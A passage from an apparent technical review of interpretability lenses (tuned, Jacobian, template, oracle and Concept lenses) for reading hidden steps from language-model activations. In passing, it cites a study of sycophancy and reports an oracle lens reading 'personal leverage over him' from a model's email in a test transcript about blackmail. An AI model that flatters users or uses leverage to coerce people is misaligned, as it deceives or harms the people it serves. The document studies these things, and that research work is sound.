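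To match the model on the spider prompt, a fitted map must produce a logit of 4 for "8". It could compute this as 2 · spider, 4 · flag, or 1.6 · spider + 0.8 · flag. Gradient descent from the identity leads to a mixture like the last one, because each step changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. Both weights therefore grow, with the weight on "spider" growing twice as fast as the weight on the flag.

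With that mixture, the lens reproduces the model's output exactly on both prompts. Setting the flag to 0 on the spider prompt lowers the lens's logit for "8" from 4 to 3.2, while the model's stays at 4. Someone who took the lens's weights to describe the model's computation would wrongly conclude that the flag contributes to the model's answer.

In the toy example, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens but makes the hidden step, "spider", harder to notice. The logit lens gave "spider" 71 per cent on the original state, while the tuned lens gives "8" 85 per cent and "spider" 12 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens also tends to skip hidden steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

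### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, first ranks directions by their influence on the lens:

influence of direction v = average KL divergence between the readouts before and after erasing v.

Erasing v means replacing the activation's component along v with that component's average over many texts. Replacing it with zero could be misleading, because if the component is large on every text, the lens may rely on it as a constant. Removing it would then damage the lens's predictions even though it carries no information about the particular text.

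The method searches for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own residual stream at the same layer, at all positions at once. They ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output changed. In the toy network, this test would show that erasing the flag changes the readout but not the output.

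At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, every direction that strongly influenced the lens also influenced the model. The rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether changing an activation affects the lens's readout and the model's output in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the activation's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text chosen at random. The changes in readout and output were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

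These are good reasons to think that the lens mostly relies on directions the model uses. The evidence is weaker for a single traced token, because influence is an average over ordinary text, and a direction that matters only in text about spiders would have a low average. The directions also may not correspond to any named concept, and both models are small by current standards.

### When to use the tuned lens

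The tuned lens is the best of these tools for predicting a model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it matched the final next-token distribution more closely than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens at every depth. This is expected, because it is the only one of the three trained to match that distribution. Researchers still use it to predict outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, trains tuned lenses for all of its models with the original settings. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses them to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

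The readout can also reveal a prediction that later layers change. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes language models reading sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. The true probability of each next token is therefore known. Tuned lens readouts from intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final output was, although the lenses never received the true values. The paper suggests that later layers may shift the prediction back towards patterns learned from ordinary text. Some of the gap could also come from how the lens is fitted, since a lens trained on many examples smooths out irregularities in the output that earlier layers do not predict.

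In early layers, the tuned lens may predict the output better than the logit lens without showing more about how the model handles a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix A was close to the identity. When they removed b, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts. The tuned lens therefore predicted the output better at those layers only because it added the same constant to every activation.

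A trained map can recover the answer from an activation before the answer is in a form that directly affects the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a small nonlinear network for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, to correct the activation before the unembedding, with the right answer as the target. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", this network was 91 per cent accurate at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero until layer 18. Tuned lenses recovered the answer only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens.

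Billa then tried to change the model's answers by adding steering vectors to its activations. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with one answer minus the average on prompts with other answers, so adding it should push the model towards the first answer. For the sequence prompts, this worked at layer 24 but had no effect at layer 13, even though the trained reader could already recover the answer at layer 5. The reader's success at a layer therefore does not mean that steering there will change the answer. The model may still use the early information, since later layers could convert it into a form that the unembedding can read. The study is a preprint by a single author.

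### Related methods with other targets

Several methods from 2023 and 2024 also translate activations but change what the translation has to match. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used matrices called linear shortcuts to estimate a later layer's activation from an earlier one. Like the tuned lens, which appeared at about the same time, these gave more accurate predictions than the logit lens. In GPT-2 and the older model BERT, the predictions from early layers often already matched the final output. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the activation through a bottleneck one hundredth of its width, which requires about 2 per cent as many weights as a full matrix.

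That version minimises the squared difference between the estimated and the actual later activation. An error then counts even where it hardly affects the unembedding's scores, whereas the tuned lens's loss counts only errors that change the readout. (If activations followed a normal distribution, a least-squares map of this kind would equal an averaged Jacobian, the quantity behind the Jacobian lens.)

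*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether one activation also contains information about tokens further ahead. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the test is whether the activation at "in" can be used to predict that "York" will follow "New". The researchers tried linear maps, and they also transplanted the activation into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. The best results came from a learned prompt, made of ten artificial token vectors optimised to bring out the information.

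At the best layers, which were in the middle of the model, this predicted the model's later tokens with over 48 per cent accuracy. The transplanted run also received the tokens in between, such as "New", and "York" is easy to guess after "New". The fair comparison is therefore a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, which scored 20.1 per cent. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy would probably be lower on text in general.

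Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to describe an activation. Barez and colleagues give the example prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which sets up a pattern of repetition. The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replaces the activation at "?" with one from another text, and reads what the model writes next. If the activation came from "webs" in the spider prompt and the model wrote "spider", that would suggest that the activation contains that concept. The method needs no training and can produce whole phrases.

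The replacement is an intervention on the second run, so it cannot show whether the original run used the concept. The model can also add information during the second run. If an activation for "United Kingdom" leads it to name London as the largest city, it may have looked up London only then. Because the transplanted activation comes from a different context, the model may also handle it badly. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that when the description makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the model under study, the model doing the describing or the prompt.

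More recent work trains the describing model for its task. LatentQA pairs activations with questions and answers about what they contain, then fine-tunes a language model to answer such questions from the activation alone. Two successors, Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders, use more varied training data. According to Barez and colleagues, studies have found that these models often reconstruct the input text from the activation and infer a plausible answer from that text. Their answers can then be correct without describing anything the first model computed.

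Gurnee and colleagues now prefer the Jacobian lens, which they developed, for readouts of single tokens. They report that, in their experience, the tuned lens added nothing useful to what the Jacobian lens and the logit lens show. The Jacobian lens is also a matrix for each layer, but they compute it from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it to the output. In the toy network, the derivative of every logit with respect to the flag is zero, so a matrix computed this way would give the flag no weight.

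## The Jacobian lens: an activation's average effect on later output

The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over many different texts. Gurnee and colleagues define it with one matrix per layer, J_ℓ, which takes the place of all the layers after ℓ:

J-lens readout at layer ℓ = softmax(unembedding × normalise(J_ℓ · stream after layer ℓ)).

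Each entry of J_ℓ is an average of slopes from many texts.

### From a small change to a matrix

Suppose we add a very small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t of one text. The change stays in the residual stream at t, where later layers compute with it, and attention heads can carry it to later positions. The final stream therefore shifts slightly at t and possibly at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

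shift in the final stream at t′ ≈ K(t, t′) · δ.

Here K(t, t′) is the Jacobian of the final stream at position t′ with respect to the activation at position t. J_ℓ is the average of K(t, t′) over all pairs with t′ at or after t, and over a thousand texts that resemble the model's training data. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs.

The lens includes later positions because a model often computes something before using it. The word "spider" is unlikely to come immediately after "webs", but the model might well output it a few tokens later. A lens that measured only effects on the output at "webs" could miss it.

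The averaging is meant to separate a concept's general effect on output from its effects in a particular text. On the spider prompt, a little more "spider" in the activation makes "8" more likely, because the text is about legs. In a text about venom, the same change would make other words more likely. In both texts, it also makes the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later. An average over a thousand texts should keep this shared effect and shrink the effects specific to each text. Gurnee and colleagues call a concept verbalizable when its representation generally makes the words for it more likely in this way.

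In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" at a range of layers and a word for the mental task, such as "imagine" or "thinking", at some others. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout at the same position went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven". In both cases, the last few layers showed only the next token of the sentence. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

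### The lens on the toy network

Suppose that half the texts in the average leave the toy network in the state (2, 0, 0, 0) and half leave it in (0, 2, 0, 0). The slope from "spider" to the logit of "8" is 3 in the spider texts and 0 in the ant texts, so it averages 1.5. The same is true of "ant" and "6":

| | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "spider" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| logit of "ant" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
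| logit of "8" | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| logit of "6" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Applying this matrix to the state (2, 0, 0, 0) gives "8" a logit of 1.5 · 2 = 3 and "spider" a logit of 2. After softmax, "8" has a probability of 68 per cent and "spider" 25 per cent. The logit lens gave "8" a logit of 0, and the network itself gives it a logit of 4.

The readout depends on which texts go into the average. If only one text in a hundred mentions spiders and the spider number is 0 in all the others, the average slope from "spider" to "8" falls to 0.03. The slope from "spider" to its own word is 1 in every text, so its average stays at 1. The lens then ranks "spider" first, with a logit of 2, compared with 0.06 for "8". Questions about numbers of legs are rare in ordinary text, so the average over a real corpus should behave more like this second case. But if a concept leads to the same other word in most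 texts, that word will also appear in the readout.

### An earlier use for single relations

Three years earlier, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians to study one relation at a time, such as "plays the instrument". For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they took the activation s at the last token of the name and the final stream o at the position where the model predicts "trumpet". They then approximated everything in between as

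o ≈ β · W · s + b.

W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is the average of o − W · s. The factor β is the same for all relations and corrects for W's underestimate of the size of the change.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether this formula gave the same first token as the full model for subjects outside the eight examples. They used 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula matched the model on more than half of the subjects. It also did better than a linear regression fitted to eight examples. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6 per cent of the time, even though GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at a single layer.

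They also used the matrices as an "attribute lens". They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first on only 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first on 54 per cent. This suggests that the activation at the subject often still encoded the true answer when the model went on to repeat the falsehood.

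The Jacobian lens has no constant term like b. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) suggests that this omission may not always matter much. In GPT-J and Llama-7b, the averaged Jacobian alone worked nearly as well as the full formula for relations between forms of a word. Hernandez and colleagues found that they needed both terms for other kinds of relation. The two methods differ more in what they average. Hernandez and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each relation, using prompts that already call for that relation. Gurnee and colleagues average over text of every kind, so one matrix per layer has to serve all concepts.

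### Computing the matrix

A backward pass starts from one output number and works back through the network, computing the slope of that number with respect to every activation. Gurnee and colleagues build J_ℓ from such passes:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the numbers in the final stream, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass from this sum.
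3. At each layer, average the resulting slopes over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix for this text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every number in the final stream, then average the matrices over all texts.

Summing over positions in step 2 avoids a separate pass for each one. An activation cannot affect earlier positions, so they contribute zero to its slopes. The procedure gives a total over later positions instead of an average, but when all texts have the same length, the result differs from the average over pairs only by a constant factor, which the lens's normalisation removes.

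Each backward pass covers all layers, but each text needs one pass for every number in a residual stream activation. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a thousand texts require about 4.1 million backward passes, which can run in batches. Far fewer texts may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens computed from ten texts found hidden steps better than the logit lens or the tuned lens, and adding the other 990 improved it modestly. Once the matrices are computed, a readout takes one more matrix multiplication than it does with the logit lens.

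Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of this recipe and found that the results were fairly similar.

| Choice | Default | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the slopes start | Stream before the last layer | Stream after the last layer | Sometimes adds noise to the readouts |
| Attention patterns | Can change in response to δ | Held fixed | Can increase the causal effect of the vectors |
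| Target positions | Present and later | Present only | Closer in kind to the logit lens |
| Target positions | Present and later | Later only | Isolates what the activation passes on to other positions |
| Combining texts | Mean of each matrix entry | Median | Slightly worse at finding hidden steps |
| Source of the texts | Similar to training data | Narrower selection, or some positions left out | No meaningful improvement |

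The default lens on Sonnet 4.5 omits the model's last layer, although the definition refers to the final residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this layer mainly adjusts next-token probabilities and contains less information about meaning. Changing an activation can alter both the information an attention head copies to another position and which positions the head copies from. The variant of the lens that holds attention patterns fixed counts only the first effect.

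### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by J_ℓ gives a matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors at layer ℓ, one for each vocabulary token. Apart from the final normalisation, a token's score in the readout is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. A researcher who wants to follow "spider" through a text can therefore compute one dot product per activation instead of ranking the whole vocabulary.

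In the toy network, the J-lens vector for "8" is (1.5, 0, 1, 0), the third row of the table above. More than half of it is "spider", because in half the texts more "spider" led to more "8". An activation that contains only "spider" can therefore score high for "8". An intervention that adds this vector to an activation would also add some "spider" along with the "8".

Real J-lens vectors overlap too, because a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers. The same activation therefore equals many different sums of J-lens vectors, and the top of a ranked list may contain several near-duplicates. To get a shorter list, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse decomposition, which looks for a small number of J-lens vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes as close as possible to the activation. The algorithm, gradient pursuit, selects vectors one at a time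 and readjusts the weights as it goes.

The toy state (2, 0, 0, 0) shows how the two methods can differ. In the ranked list, "8" comes first with a score of 3 and "spider" second with 2. But the state is exactly twice the vector for "spider", which is (1, 0, 0, 0), so a sparse decomposition lists "spider" and leaves "8" out.

The J-space at a layer is the set of all points that such a decomposition can reach with a limited number of J-lens vectors. Without the limit, the J-space would typically include every possible activation. Gurnee and colleagues usually set the limit at 25 or fewer because they found that no more than about 25 vectors are meaningfully active at once. They compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness places in the brain, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

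The nearest point in the J-space accounts for only a small part of an activation. This part made up at most 10 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from their average, at every layer. The rest includes information that the model uses but is not about to put into words. A readout may therefore omit something the output depends on, such as whatever kept the model writing Spanish in the experiment with unstated languages.

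### Is the average a least-squares fit?

An average of slopes may not describe the model's behaviour on any single text. In the toy example, the average slope is 1.5, but the actual slope is always either 3 or 0. Two preprints from 2026 propose mathematical descriptions of what such an average captures.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate it to ordinary regression. Let h be an activation and f(h) the average of the final stream over the present and later positions. Among all matrices W and constants b, the combination W · h + b that predicts f(h) with the smallest squared error has

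W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹,

where Cov stands for covariance. To connect this with slopes, Yan and colleagues write p(h) for the probability density of activations and s(h) for the gradient of log p(h). Integration by parts then gives

average Jacobian of f = −average of f(h) · s(h)ᵀ.

If activations follow a normal distribution, s(h) equals −Cov(h)⁻¹ · (h − mean of h). Putting this into the equation turns the right-hand side into W*, so the average Jacobian and the least-squares matrix are the same. The result is a form of Stein's lemma, a theorem from statistics. For any other distribution, s(h) contains an extra term r(h), and the two matrices differ:

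W* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) · r(h)ᵀ.

A separate error arises because no single matrix can reproduce a curved function. When Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found larger errors in earlier layers. They think this is why readouts from early layers make little sense.

The toy network shows the effect of a distribution that is far from normal. The spider number is either 2 or 0, and the last layer adds 4 or 0 to "8". A straight line fitted to these two cases has a slope of 2, but the actual slopes average 1.5.

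The derivation also treats the final stream as a function of this one activation, but in a real model the stream depends on activations at other positions as well. A number like the toy network's flag may then predict something that reaches the answer through a different token. A least-squares fit would give that number some weight even though its slope is zero, so the equivalence fails where observational and causal measures should disagree. This may be part of why the tuned lens skips hidden steps that the Jacobian lens shows.

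### Which positions dominate the average

Yan and colleagues also measured the energy of each pair of positions, which they define as the squared size of the pair's Jacobian. They found that a small share of pairs holds most of the total energy. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it, a pattern they call "short horizons" because it mostly concerns the next token. Others involve particular positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones, which they call "sparse concepts".

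If the remaining pairs mainly add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. To test this, Yan and colleagues computed lenses from 200 texts using only the highest-energy pairs. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known hidden step appeared among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs used | All six tasks, average | Multilingual prompts | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
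| All | 18.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 | 38.5 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 48.4 | 16.4 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 31.6 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 33.6 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 30.4 | 16.8 |

Keeping the top 10 or 20 per cent helped on average, most of all on multilingual prompts. It did not help on multi-step questions, such as the spider prompt. A lens also scores higher on this count when it shows a concept in more places, whether or not the model is using the concept there.

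The last two rows are evidence against the proposed division into two patterns, in which pairs of different positions carry the concepts and same-position pairs carry the next token. Under that division, removing the same-position pairs should have left the count unchanged. On average, removing them lowered the count and made the lens worse at predicting the next token. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two patterns are more closely connected than they appeared in the plots, and describe the work as still in progress.

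### A preference for stable effects

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the least-squares explanation. Transformer activations are far from normally distributed, because a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this with the term r(h), but the more r(h) matters, the less the comparison with regression explains. Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions have a large effect in the averaged matrix, whatever the distribution of activations.

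Let v be a direction of length 1 in the activation, and K · v the effect that a small change along v has on the final stream at some later position. Ostrow and colleagues describe each direction by three quantities:

- a(v), the magnitude, is the average size of K · v.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, shows how far the effect points the same way at every later position. It is the size of the effect after averaging over later positions, averaged over contexts and divided by a(v).
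- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, shows how far the effect points the same way in different contexts. It is the size of the effect after averaging over both positions and contexts, divided by the size after averaging over positions alone.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying all three quantities cancels the denominators and leaves the size of J_ℓ · v. The largest effect that the matrix can have on a vector of length 1, its leading singular value σ₁, is therefore

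σ₁ = max over v of ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v).

In the toy network, the spider direction's effect on the final stream is (1, 0, 3, 0) in the spider texts, with size 3.16, and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the ant texts, with size 1. The average of these sizes, a(v), is 2.08. The average of the two effects is (1, 0, 1.5, 0), with size 1.80, so the context coherence is 1.80/2.08 = 0.87. The lag coherence is 1 because there is only one position.

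Each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of the matrix's singular directions, weighted by their singular values, so the preference carries over to readouts. A concept with a strong effect will still have little influence on J_ℓ if that effect changes from word to word, as with parts of speech, or if the context can reverse it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that has declared "today is opposite day". A concept can therefore be missing from a readout because its effects cancel out in the average, even if they are large on the prompt in question.

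The formula accounts for two observations from Sonnet 4.5. When a model is told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, keeping "orange" active at every position helps it follow the instruction, and the lens gives more weight to such stable information. The formula measures average effect on later output rather than variance, so the J-space can account for very little of the variance. In the toy network, a flag that jumped between 0 and 100 would dominate the variance of the state and still have no effect in J_ℓ.

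The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any collection of Jacobians and cannot show that a direction corresponds to a concept. Ostrow and colleagues tested whether it predicts what a lens finds in two-layer transformers. The transformers learned to predict symbols generated by three hidden states, each moving around a ring of possible values. In one experiment, the states differed in how long they persisted, which should change only the magnitude. In another, they differed in speed, which should lower the lag coherence of the faster ones. In both experiments, the leading directions of the lens almost always matched the states in the predicted order.

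The theory was less accurate about context. When an extra symbol reversed the meaning of a state half the time, the theory predicted a context coherence of zero, but it was much higher in the trained transformers. All of these networks are far smaller and simpler than a language model. Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave before averaging, so effects that alternate from token to token no longer cancel. They have tested these lenses only on the same small task.

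### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no vector for a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. When a hidden step was "photosynthesis", the lens could show at best "phot". On a test transcript about blackmail, it gave "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess the full words. The method does not extend directly to such words because the probability of a second token depends on the first, which the model has not yet produced.

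Gurnee and colleagues describe two extensions. Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position, which gives a vector μ_w for each layer. The word's template is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all passages, and λI is a small constant added for numerical stability. The template is the direction that best separates passages leading up to w from the others. It requires no derivatives, but Stein's lemma links it to the Jacobian lens. For normally distributed activations, and if the next word depended only on this one activation, the template would approximate the averaged gradient of the probability of w.

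The two lenses performed comparably on single-token concepts. On multi-step questions, the template lens found hidden steps about equally often whether they were one token long or four, while the Jacobian lens did much worse as the length increased. But the template lens relies on correlation, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. A few words also rank near the top for many unrelated texts, so the researchers filter them out by hand. Adding a word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

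The oracle lens does not need a preset list of phrases. Gurnee and colleagues train one model to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector, and then freeze it. They use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose a set of phrases for an activation. The oracle earns a higher reward when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors reconstructs the activation more closely. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these sums accounted for 31 per cent of the variance on average, after rescaling to give all directions equal variance. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, the oracle's phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him".

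Phrases like these are easier to interpret than "black", but a trained model that writes fluent text can write things that the activation does not contain. Freezing the first model should limit this, because that model then cannot adapt to what the oracle makes up. Gurnee and colleagues only suspect that the risk is lower than with related methods that train both models together. The oracle lens also takes much more compute than the other two.

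*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces the Concept Lens, which avoids both the fixed list and the extra training. It takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens as possible beginnings and has the model complete each one with the original prompt in context. For "black", the candidates might include "black hole". To get a vector for each candidate, the researchers ask the model to keep the candidate in mind and follow this with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They subtract what is common to all candidates from the activations on that sentence, then average the result. Finally, they rank the candidates by how closely each vector's effect, as estimated by J_ℓ, matches that of the activation under study.

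They tested this on 2,400 prompts whose hidden step spans several tokens, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if the right concept appeared in the top ten at any of the middle layers they examined. The average success rate was 36.6 per cent for the Jacobian lens, 21.7 per cent for the template lens and 54.5 per cent for the R-lens. The R-lens averages in the same way as the Jacobian lens but changes how gradients pass back through the network. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted R-lens matrices for eight models.

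Most failures occurred because the candidates did not include the right concept. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten on 80 to 99 per cent of prompts. The model may infer a concept from the prompt, so the fact that it proposes one is not in itself evidence about the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9 per cent of the time. Only comparing the vectors tests whether the activation contains the concept.

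## How far a readout can be trusted

A lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any activation, even one made of random numbers. Researchers check how often the list is right by testing the lens on prompts whose hidden step they already know, such as the spider prompt. A lens that only repeated the input or predicted the next token would not show "spider" there.

### Scoring a lens on known hidden steps

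Gurnee and colleagues compiled six families of such prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, and text with typos. For each prompt, they specified the hidden step, always a single token, and one position where they looked for it. Pass@k is the share of hidden steps that appear among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer.

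Suppose a lens ranks "spider" 40th, 3rd and 12th at three layers. Its best rank is 3, so the prompt counts as a failure for k = 1 and k = 2, and as a success from k = 3 upwards. To get a single number, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the hidden step first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to K, a prompt with best rank r contributes about

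1 − log r / log K.

With K = 100, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a best rank of 10 contributes 0.5, and a best rank of 100 or worse contributes 0. Moving from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore adds as much as moving from rank 10 to rank 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest in all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two families the lenses are read at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the subject of the text. The tuned lens is trained only to match the next-token distribution, so its training gives it no pressure to show the subject there.

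The tuned lens also skips hidden steps when the next token is informative. Gurnee and colleagues think it picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer. In one example, where the hidden step is "Mars" and the answer is "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" lower in the list at some layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58 per cent of the depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Gurnee and colleagues chose this example to show how the tuned and logit lenses fail, so it helps to explain the scores but is not separate evidence.

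The order reverses when the lenses are ranked by how closely their readouts match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens matches it best, though in early layers only because of its constant term. The Jacobian lens matches it worst, with a larger KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this poor match as an advantage of their Jacobian lens, since a readout that ranks "spider" first cannot also rank the model's output, "8", first. This is reasonable, but a broken lens would also match poorly, so the poor match is not evidence that the lens works.

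For each lens, they also removed the activation's component along the lens's vector for the hidden step and measured how much the output changed. On multi-step questions, the change, measured by KL divergence, was about twice as large for the Jacobian lens as for either of the others. In models of three sizes, swapping one hidden step for another also produced the expected answer more often with the Jacobian lens's vectors than with those of the other lenses.

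### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers who ran this comparison also developed the Jacobian lens, and they tested it on their employer's models, whose weights are not public. They released their code and prompts, so others can repeat the tests on open models but cannot check the original scores.

The causal measures also favour the Jacobian lens by design, because removing a direction chosen for its average effect on the output should disturb the output more than removing one chosen without derivatives. But the definition does not guarantee that removing "spider" will affect an output of "8", so the result is still some evidence for the lens. Exchanging hidden steps is a more informative test because the model must produce a particular new answer, whereas KL divergence measures any change in the output, including damage.

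Scoring each lens by its best layer gives it many chances to show a word by luck. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 layers. If an irrelevant word had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the top k at each layer, independently of the others, it would reach the top k in at least one layer on 22 per cent of prompts (1 − 0.99²⁵). Searching 20 positions as well would raise this to 99 per cent. The true figures would be lower because readouts at neighbouring layers are similar. All three lenses get the same 25 layers, but a lens that shows the same answer across layers has fewer independent chances than one whose list keeps changing.

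The same scoring rule can hide real differences between lenses. Anthropic published outside researchers' invited comments on the paper as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes that a hidden step often stays in the residual stream until late layers, where the logit lens works well. The logit lens then gets full credit even if it showed nothing in earlier layers. Versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so he attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured lead to including effects on later tokens.

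Pass@k also doesn't penalize wrong words. A list of ten tokens that includes "spider" counts as a success whatever the other nine are. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with citrus fruits and mental arithmetic, repeated over many trials, gives some idea of how often a particular wrong word appears. They checked whether the target was the top token at any layer and position while the model copied its sentence. The target almost never appeared without an instruction to think about it, but appeared on a substantial share of trials with one. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear less often than telling it to concentrate, but more often than giving no instruction. A bare mention could bring up the concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so a word in a readout may only mean that the prompt mentioned it.

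### Reproductions on open models

The spider example works in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies two lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, and the concept ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. In the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. This is only one prompt, but the result matches the Jacobian lens's reported advantage in the middle layers.

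*JLence*, a personal code repository, reimplements the Jacobian lens for four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For one prompt, the answer is "Paris", the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the hidden step is "France". In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 and the logit lens did so at layer 31. The Jacobian lens ranked "France" second to fourth over the same stretch. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it tens of thousands of places down until about layer 22. Only the ranks of "France" concern the hidden step, although the repository presents the ranks of both words as evidence of hidden reasoning. The early ranks of "Paris" suggest that the Jacobian lens, too, can show an answer ahead of time.

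The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depended on model size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens matched the model's top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the Jacobian lens matched it on 10.7 per cent of tokens at layer 19, compared with 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens predicted the output worst. The models differ greatly in size, and a lens scores well on this measure by showing the output, so these results don't establish which lens is better at finding hidden steps.

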